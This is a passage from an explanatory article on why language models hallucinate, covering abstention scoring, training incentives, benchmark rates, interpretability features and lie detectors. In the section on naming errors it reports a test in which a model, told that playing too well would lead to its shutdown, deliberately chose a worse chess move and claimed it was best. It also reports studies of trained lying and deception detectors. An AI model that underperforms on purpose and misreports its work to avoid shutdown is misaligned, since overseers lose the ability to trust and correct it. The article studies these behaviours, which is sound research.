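Partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive without negative scores. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and an error earns 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-L$, where $L = t/(1-t)$, which are the scores in the penalty scheme. A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to one that deducts three points for an error.

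No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. A penalty also helps only if the model has some idea of how likely its answer is to be right. If it is 95% sure that the user should walk to the car wash, it should give that answer under every penalty in the table. The argument therefore applies best to errors like the invented birthdays, where the model's probability was spread over many answers.

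### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common accuracy-only scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some faults, such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

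One of the other nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, based on the confidence models attach to their answers. Calibration error is useful, but it doesn't measure hallucination, since even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong most of the time.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues mention one on social bias, in which two people run from a bombing and the model has to recognize that the text doesn't show who did it. They argue that such tests rarely appear among the headline results.

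A test of two OpenAI models shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
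| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI's earlier published figures show a similar pattern, with o4-mini right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, and GPT-5-mini right on 22% and wrong on 26%. If each error loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, though a model that never answered would beat both.

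When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about six more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Most of its abstentions had been sensible, but every one had lowered its plain accuracy score.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks' existing questions but telling the model how errors and abstentions will be scored, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

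They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, using a method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it responds "I don't know". They wanted to know which kinds of scoring would give a developer a reason to adopt this check.

Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

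| Model | Plain accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also threw out some right answers, so it lowered accuracy every time. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score.

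That reversal happened whether or not the question mentioned the penalty, so the penalty itself causes it. Stating the rule also helped, because models adjusted to it without further training. Explaining the scoring in the prompt raised Grok 4's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

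Abstaining is pointless under an open rubric with no penalty for errors, so for that case Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. They report that this also helps. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The gain shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether open rubrics make abstention attractive.

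The researchers acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical limit, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain appropriately when a prompt states the penalty and still guess too readily in ordinary conversation.

### Does the scoring cause the errors users see?

These experiments show which models and methods a scoring rule favors, but they don't show that the rule made today's chatbots guess. That would be true only if accuracy-based rewards make models abstain less and developers used such rewards to train or select their chatbots.

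Good evidence for the effect of the rewards comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), which studied a common way of improving a model's reasoning. The model attempts problems with known solutions, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small open-weight models on about 40,000 competition math problems. As in an accuracy benchmark, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

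The models then had to deal with problems with no single answer. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 and 7/17. The original problem says the numbers start at 1, but the altered version leaves this out. A conventionally trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that the erased number was 37. That fits the numbers from 27 to 44, but erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69 gives the same average.

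Shi and colleagues found that ordinary training could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. After it, the models refused at most 8% of the unanswerable math problems, although the prompt invited them to say "I don't know". The researchers then repeated the training with unanswerable versions of 10% of the problems, and rewarded only refusals on those. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 75% on the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set, and from 1% to 70% on a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

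The remedy changed accuracy by five percentage points or less on four of the five sets of answerable problems. On the fifth, a set of only 40 competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly learned to refuse the math problems.

This is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers can train a model out of abstaining. But learning to spot flawed problems may not teach a model to recognize gaps in its own knowledge. Careful reading can reveal the flaw in an unanswerable problem, whereas a question about an obscure birthday is valid even if the model doesn't know the answer.

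Rewarding refusal can also make a model refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested several simple training schemes on models that search for information. When models learned by reinforcement from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led them to refuse 99.9% of the time. By the threshold formula, that reward should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. A likely explanation is that an untrained model is right so rarely that refusing earns more reward, and a model that always refuses gets no practice at answering and so can't improve. Training on examples of refusal had the opposite problem, and refusal rates stayed at around 10–13%.

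Developers may have a technical reason to reward only right answers, even if they don't care about leaderboards. Such rewards are easy to compute and improve reasoning, whereas rewards for abstention need careful tuning. The reward used in training causes guessing more directly than public benchmarks do, and benchmarks matter mainly to the extent that they influence which reward developers choose.

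The evidence that benchmarks drive developers' decisions is weaker. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and OpenAI's own post says evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more than o4-mini and was slightly less accurate as a result, so accuracy isn't the only thing developers select for.

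A rival explanation is that human raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, so reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to sound sure. Shi and colleagues mention that preference training may favor fluency over factual accuracy, but their experiment doesn't test this. Under WildBench's instructions, a rater could prefer a flawed answer to none. Kalai and colleagues, however, credit human feedback with reducing hallucinations, so raters' preferences can evidently either increase or reduce them.

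Scoring incentives help explain why the finished chatbot still gives an answer when it could say it is unsure. They don't explain the causes of error that operate before any scoring. A base model already tends to guess because of how it learned to predict text, and a model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored.

Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Training that rewards guessing could be expected to produce this behavior, but so could a preference for confident prose. More capable models are not necessarily more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

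### Measured rates in late 2026

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and testers disagree about what belongs in the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions by a company that compares AI models, reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it applies a penalty of 1.
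- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which include abstentions and partly right answers.

The last of these is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, even if it couldn't have answered any question correctly.

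Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are 13% of the answers it gave, leaving partly right answers aside. Its hallucination rate is much higher, about 57%, because that rate counts the same wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

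The same calculation works for earlier leaders, using figures that Artificial Analysis published for GPT-5.5 and Artificial Analysis published for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Net score | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
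| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Scores have risen quickly since the test came out in November 2025, when even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the improvement. Some of the improvement comes from broader knowledge, which leaves models with fewer questions to guess on.

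Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Two versions of Gemini 4 have rates of 4%, so they answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so they answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Its low rate is a sign of frequent abstention rather than wide knowledge.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 is better depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score $79 - 9 \times 12 = -29$, which is worse than giving no answers. A Gemini 4 model that got half the questions right would have got only 2% wrong and would score $50 - 9 \times 2 = 32$.

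These questions are hard by design, so the rates don't predict how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model from the previous generation, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response can contain many claims. If errors were independent, a response with seven or eight claims would contain at least one about 6% of the time.

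Invented references were once the best-known kind of hallucination. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that a Stanford study found the newest models hardly ever produce them, though they have become more likely to agree with the user.

Models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model answers easy questions correctly on every repeated attempt, so a single mistake counts as a failure. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

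Some published rates can't be interpreted. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination test and omits even the number of questions.

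## Whether a model registers that it is guessing

A student who guesses on an exam usually knows it is a guess. A chatbot's invented birthday reads the same whether or not anything similar happened inside the model. Three rival names for such errors, "bullshit", "shameless guess" and "lie", imply different accounts of what happened. Researchers can partly test these accounts by examining the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes to produce each token. Here, a model "registers" that it is guessing if this activity reliably differs when it lacks the answer, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

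### Three names and what they predict

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar tries to hide the truth while a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google, draws the same contrast and describes a bullshitter as someone who predicts what the listener wants to hear and says it, without knowing or caring whether it is true.

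The blogger Scott Alexander prefers the term "shameless guess" to "hallucination" (*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, March 2026). He imagines a student who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico. "John Smith" has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which is better than leaving the answer blank, but most students would be too embarrassed to write it. Alexander says that models lack this embarrassment and that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. The claim about training is true of accuracy-only scoring but not of pretraining. In his view, the model gives its real best answer and registers that it is probably wrong.

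Alexander first called his post "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Friends talked him out of the title, but he still likes the description. A lie requires more than a poor guess, however. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) say in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a model lies only if it states something it knows to be false.

| Name | What it predicts inside the model when an answer is false |
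|---|---|
| Bullshit | Nothing tracks whether the answer is true, or something does but has no influence on what the model says |
| Shameless guess | A signal indicates that the answer is probably wrong, and the model has no better one |
| Lie | The model represents its answer as false, usually because it also represents the right one |

A model's guess can be hard to tell apart from a lie. If a model gives a date a probability of 1/365, it has in a sense represented that date as almost certainly wrong. But stating the date misleads the user mainly about how much information the model has, because the model has no better date to give.

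One practical test is whether the model gives a better answer in other circumstances. Hopkins and colleagues asked models questions neutrally, asked again under some pressure to answer differently, and looked for contradictions. Guesses can also contradict each other by chance, as DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays did without any pressure. Some answers in the study changed at random in this way. When the researchers had GPT-5 review the suspected lies with fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed.

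### A default of declining to answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether the model answers or declines. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular subject or situation, such as sports or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

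Without the chat format, the model guessed. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the chat assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which make an apology more probable. They are therefore active by default, whatever the user asks.
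2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features tied to that person activate "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Others, such as those related to basketball, can then determine the answer.

To test this account, the researchers altered some features while the model was running. When they activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with something like "Underspecified".

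The mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question, and activating them in the Batson question made it invent an answer.

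This helps explain invented references, which the share of one-off facts could not explain. A model that has not stored a title may answer anyway because it recognizes the author. This is also a reason not to call the error a shameless guess, since the features that would have marked the answer as doubtful were suppressed.

The evidence comes from one model and a handful of prompts. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

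### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in other models. They mainly studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and asked about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

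In each model, one feature was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller model, the "unknown" feature responded to the player "Wilson Brown", the movie "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often, as expected.

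The features also affected the models' behavior. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost every time. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise refused to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

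Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features affected refusals in the chat model. Pretraining alone therefore seems to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training then links to refusal. This is evidence against the strongest version of the "bullshit" account, in which nothing inside the model tracks what it has learned.

But the signal has little effect on a model's answers about its own knowledge. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew each entity. Its answers favored "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the two features shifted the answers only slightly in the expected direction.

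The "shameless guess" account mainly concerns cases in which a model answers wrongly instead of declining, so the researchers removed all refusals and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the best such feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its activation just before the model began its answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732.

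This is the most direct evidence that a model can register uncertainty and still answer. The signal is unreliable, though, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of self-knowledge may apply only to recalling facts.

### Questions about things that do not exist

If models can register that a name is unfamiliar, they should do well on questions about invented things. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on such questions. Its 62,411 nonexistent concepts recombine parts of real ones. For example, "entermolecule chemistry" is "nuclear chemistry" with "nuclear" replaced by a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". Others include the "Battle for Wagner" and the "Delta Air train crash".

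They discarded any concept that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each remaining concept existed, or asked for its meaning, date or place as if it did. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and any response that did not abstain counted as a hallucination.

The models hallucinated much less when asked directly whether a term existed than when asked what it meant. Across the six models that took the full test, the rates were 16.2% and 33.4%, respectively. The gap was wider for some of the other models. The table gives rates on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

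| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

GPT-OSS-20B affirmed the existence of only 4% of the terms but named a place of discovery for 73%, so it must have named places for many terms whose existence it did not affirm. The contradiction test for lies would mark this as suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that "Does it exist?" makes "no" an obvious possible answer, while "Where was it discovered?" makes a place name the most likely continuation. The model may have the information it needs to decline the second question but fail to use it. Jung and Gonen measured only responses, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

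The questions about meaning are weaker evidence than the others. A reader who has never heard of "levamisole dermatitis" can still work out roughly what it would be, but a model that does the same without a caveat counts as hallucinating. A web search also suggested that 4.6% of the concepts checked actually exist, though removing them did not change the findings.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model recognizes what it doesn't know. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate on the full test (7.3%), but it also declined to answer relatively often about concepts that exist. The model could have a strong default of declining, which familiar names only partly suppress.

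Abstentions can also contain false or invented information, which Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 they checked by hand. Mistral 7B, for instance, wrote that the Delta Air train crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

Larger models were not consistently better. Among the Qwen 3 models, performance generally improved up to 14 billion weights, but the 32-billion-weight version was worse. Llama's rate on the meaning of invented terms rose from 26% with 8 billion weights to 51% with 70 billion. A larger model recognizes more of the real words inside an invented term, so its "known answer" features might misfire more often, but this is speculation.

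The results probably also apply to real but obscure concepts. Models that abstained more on nonexistent concepts also abstained more on rare ones (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with abstention on common concepts was only 0.31.

### The claim that hallucinating models fail lie detectors

Alexander's main evidence that models know they are guessing is that "the model activates features related to deception" during a hallucination. In an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*, he similarly wrote that the internal pattern representing honesty weakens whenever a model hallucinates, and concluded that models are lying. That post relies on *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), so the paper is the most likely source of the later claim.

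Zou and colleagues told a model to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others. They then looked for the direction in its internal activity that best separated the two conditions. This direction correctly separated new examples of the same kind more than 90% of the time. Their lie detector adds up, for each token, how far the model's activity points away from honesty.

The paper supports the claim about hallucinations with one sentence and no figures. That sentence reports that the detector can identify deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements. The detector also reacted when a model merely discussed lying, for example by mentioning that a false grade might "raise suspicion".

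Levy examined this weakness in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, using a similar detector for the model Mistral-7B. The detector responded to hallucinations, such as a list of ingredients for a made-up "Grinmoss Potion", but also to fiction requested by a user, correct code, and a correct subtraction about "qubiots" instead of dollars. Levy suggests that it responds whenever the model is doing something other than recalling a fact.

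This undermines Alexander's inference. Because the detector also reacts to correct arithmetic, its reaction to a hallucination can't show that the model is lying. One would expect the same reading if the model were guessing or dealing with unfamiliar material. He may still be partly right that models register their guesses, but Ferrando and colleagues' results support that conclusion better than the lie detector does.

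Zou and colleagues have stronger evidence of something like dishonesty in a different kind of error, wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they adjusted the internal activity of a LLaMA 2 chat model with 13 billion weights to make it more honest, its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 54.0%. This suggests the model had information about the right answers that it wasn't using, and the researchers conclude that it knowingly gave false ones.

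Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which a model's output conflicts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They found that probes often do better merely because they are better calibrated on questions with uncertain answers. They call the conflict deception only when the probe confidently contradicts the output. If the probe is unsure, they call the error a confabulation, which adds another definition to those already in use.

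### Newer attempts to read doubt and deceit

More recent lie detectors work less well on types of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied. On the types of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75. The models seemed to learn surface features of each type, such as agreement with the user, rather than a general sign of deceit.

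*Did You Lie?*, a study that the UK's AI Security Institute presents among its research, tested lie detectors that use a model's internal activity on 31 open-weight models. When a prompt told the models to lie, these detectors worked better on the more capable ones. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie and checked from their written reasoning that they still believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these trained models.

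Detectors built for hallucinations have a similar problem. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of the leading methods' success to accidental patterns in the test data, and finds that the methods perform poorly on new kinds of data. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' experiment involving similar scientists, where detectors using internal activity did only slightly better than chance.

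Still, the signals can be useful in a setting they were built for. The company Goodfire trained probes to spot likely hallucinations from a model's internal activity, then used the probes' readings as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* reports that this reduced hallucinations without side effects, and that the probes still worked as monitors afterward. So internal activity contains information about errors that the model's ordinary answers don't fully reflect, though researchers haven't found one general signal in it that the model is guessing.

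### Training on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also weaken any protection these signals offer against hallucination. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model on questions and answers that included facts it did not already know. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and it hallucinated more as it learned them.

The work on known and unknown names suggests a possible reason. Developers discourage hallucination by including training examples in which the right response is to decline, as Google did for Gemma 2. Examples that present an unfamiliar fact as the right response have the opposite effect, because they train the model to answer confidently while the "unknown" feature is active. The feature might remain after such training but no longer affect the answer. Testing this would require measuring the feature and its effects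 before and after fine-tuning.

Later evidence from specialized models is mixed. Jung and Gonen compared three of them with general models from the same families, using invented terms from the relevant field:

| Field | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

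The two Mistral comparisons fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding, but MedGemma hallucinated far less than its general counterpart. None of these comparisons is a true replication, because the specialized models differ from the general ones in more than the number of new facts in their training. But they show that training on expert material doesn't by itself teach a model the limits of its expertise.

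### Which name fits which error

"Shameless guess" is the best of the three names for many answers about unfamiliar people and things, because models often contain a signal that a name is unfamiliar, and some wrong answers come with a measurable sign of doubt. The term fits less well when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer, as with Karpathy's paper. The model was guessing there too, but it apparently didn't register that it was.

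"Bullshit" is the wrong term if it means that no signal inside the model tracks which facts it has learned, but it is more defensible if it means that the signal exists and doesn't control the answer. The second meaning is hard to distinguish from a shameless guess, since both predict an internal warning that doesn't control the answer. Smith's version, in which the speaker says what the listener wants to hear, fits sycophantic answers better than invented birthdays.

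The word "lie" should be kept for cases in which the model demonstrably has a better answer. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a model found the winning move in a chess position. When it was told in its instructions that playing too well would lead to its permanent shutdown, it chose a worse move and claimed it was the best. Even here, the researchers warn that a prompt or an assigned role might change what a model believes. An invented birthday doesn't meet this standard, because there is no sign that the model has the right date.

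A signal that researchers can decode is also not necessarily a belief. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, which is why the experiments that changed features and observed the effects matter. Even a signal the model uses may be too simple to count as a belief. A spell-checker registers that a word is missing from its dictionary and underlines it, but few people would say it believes the word is misspelled. Smith doubts that every fact a model might be said to believe corresponds to a simple internal pattern, even if some do.

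These experiments also do not measure whether a model intends to deceive. Smith and Chughtai (2025) distinguish strategic deception from hallucination and from saying something known to be false without meaning to deceive. A model's internal uncertainty about a date would not show that it gave the date to mislead anyone.

None of the three terms fits the car-wash error well. The question contains no unfamiliar name to keep the "can't answer" features active, and cars and car washes are familiar concepts, so a signal that separates known names from unknown ones would probably give no warning. Some of the open-weight models that Li and colleagues examined also favored "walk" by enormous odds, so their probabilities gave no sign of a guess.

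## Why models give the typical answer to an atypical case

A model may advise someone who wants to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 meters away. Walking is the right choice for most errands at that distance, but this one requires taking the car. In errors of this kind, the model gives the modal answer, meaning the one that is right for most similar cases, even though a decisive detail makes it wrong in this case. A model can make this error even when it has all the relevant knowledge, so facts that are rare in the training text can't be the whole explanation.

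A model's most probable output depends on its weights and the prompt, so it can differ from the modal answer, which depends on the world, although the two often coincide. Text is an uneven record of the world. News reports cover plane crashes but not safe landings, so a model that learned only from news would overestimate the danger of flying. A model's most probable output can even be an answer that is almost never right. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, as a famous singer there.

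### Missing, underweighted and outvoted details

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the decisive detail. Suppose a user asks whether to walk or drive to a shop 50 meters away, without mentioning that they need to bring back a sofa. If 99 in 100 people who ask this can walk, "walk" is the best guess, even though it is wrong for the person with the sofa. The model could ask a question first, but that is worth everyone's time only if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

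If the user does mention the sofa and the model still recommends walking, the model has given the detail too little weight. Wu and colleagues found evidence of this in tasks with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. When they asked about the underlying common sense without the misleading task, models that had failed could often supply it. But this follow-up covered cases in which the model had noticed the problem and carried on anyway, so it is weaker evidence about models that never mentioned the problem.

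A model can also weigh a detail correctly and still give everyone the same answer. Suppose the facts in a question leave one answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with 40%. A model that always picks the more probable answer is right for 60% of users and wrong for the other 40%. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would be right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Giving everyone the same answer is therefore sensible when there is one right answer and nothing more to learn. It does harm when the model could have asked for more information, or when variety is useful in itself.

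### The car wash in odds

Some invented numbers show how little a model has to underweight a detail to be wrong every time. Suppose that among questions about short trips, typical cases, in which the person can leave the car at home, outnumber atypical ones by 99 to 1. Suppose also that the words "car wash" are 1,000 times as likely to appear in an atypical case as in a typical one. Dividing the starting odds by this factor gives the odds after reading the words:

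$$\frac{P(\text{typical} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{atypical} \mid \text{words})} = \frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.1$$

The typical reading still has a probability of about 9%, which allows for people who only want to buy something at the car wash. If the model gives the words only 50-fold weight as evidence, the odds in favor of the typical reading are $99/50 = 1.98$, a probability of 66%.

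| Weight the model gives "car wash" | Probability of the typical reading | Answer if the model always takes the more probable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the words) | 99% | Walk |
| 50 | 66% | Walk |
| 90 | 52% | Walk |
| 110 | 47% | Drive |
| 1,000 | 9% | Drive |

At a weight of 50, the model has moved a long way toward the right answer, but it still says "walk" every time. A small further increase, from 90 to 110, changes the answer from always wrong to always right. This may be one reason slight rewordings and new model versions can reverse the answer to such a question.

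Li and colleagues measured something close to these quantities in their seven open-weight models. They asked the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and, for comparison, asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. In every model, the preference for walking weakened similarly with distance for both trips. Within each model, the car wash shifted the odds toward driving by roughly the same factor at every distance. That factor ranged from about 7 in one model to about 24,000 in another.

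Even so, in six of the seven models, the preference for walking short distances outweighed this shift. They switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers away. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving at every distance because its preference for walking was weak. It favored walking by only about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee 10 meters away, so a 12-fold shift was enough to reverse its answer. Distance would not affect the preference of a model that treated the car as a requirement, but it affected the preference of all seven models.

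These measurements come from models that had to answer immediately. Writing out reasoning first can change whether a model gives the typical answer, as it did when Jo had a model describe the situation and task before answering.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and their colleagues propose that models give too little weight to details because associations in the training data compete. A frequent association suppresses a rarer one that the question calls for, an effect they call knowledge overshadowing. For example, "North Korea" is so strongly linked to its leader that the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

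To test this, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. The statements came in two groups, one more common than the other, which shared most of their wording. Each group had its own distinguishing tokens and correct ending, just as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". An overshadowing error occurred when the model gave the common group's ending to a prompt from the rarer group. The researchers divided the rate of these errors by the rate at which the model correctly completed the common statements, and called the result $R$.

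They then varied one factor at a time:

- **Popularity, $P$,** is the number of common statements for each rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- **Length, $L$,** is the length of the shared and distinguishing wording together, divided by the length of the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word out of seven sets the question apart, so $L$ is 7.
- **Model size, $S$,** ranged from 160 million to 13 billion weights.

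In each case, $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the factor. For popularity, the relationship is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying $P$ by five therefore adds the same amount to $R$ whether it goes from 2 to 10 or from 10 to 50. The line can't continue forever, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Within the tested range, though, it was a good guide. When the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary language, the fitted lines predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

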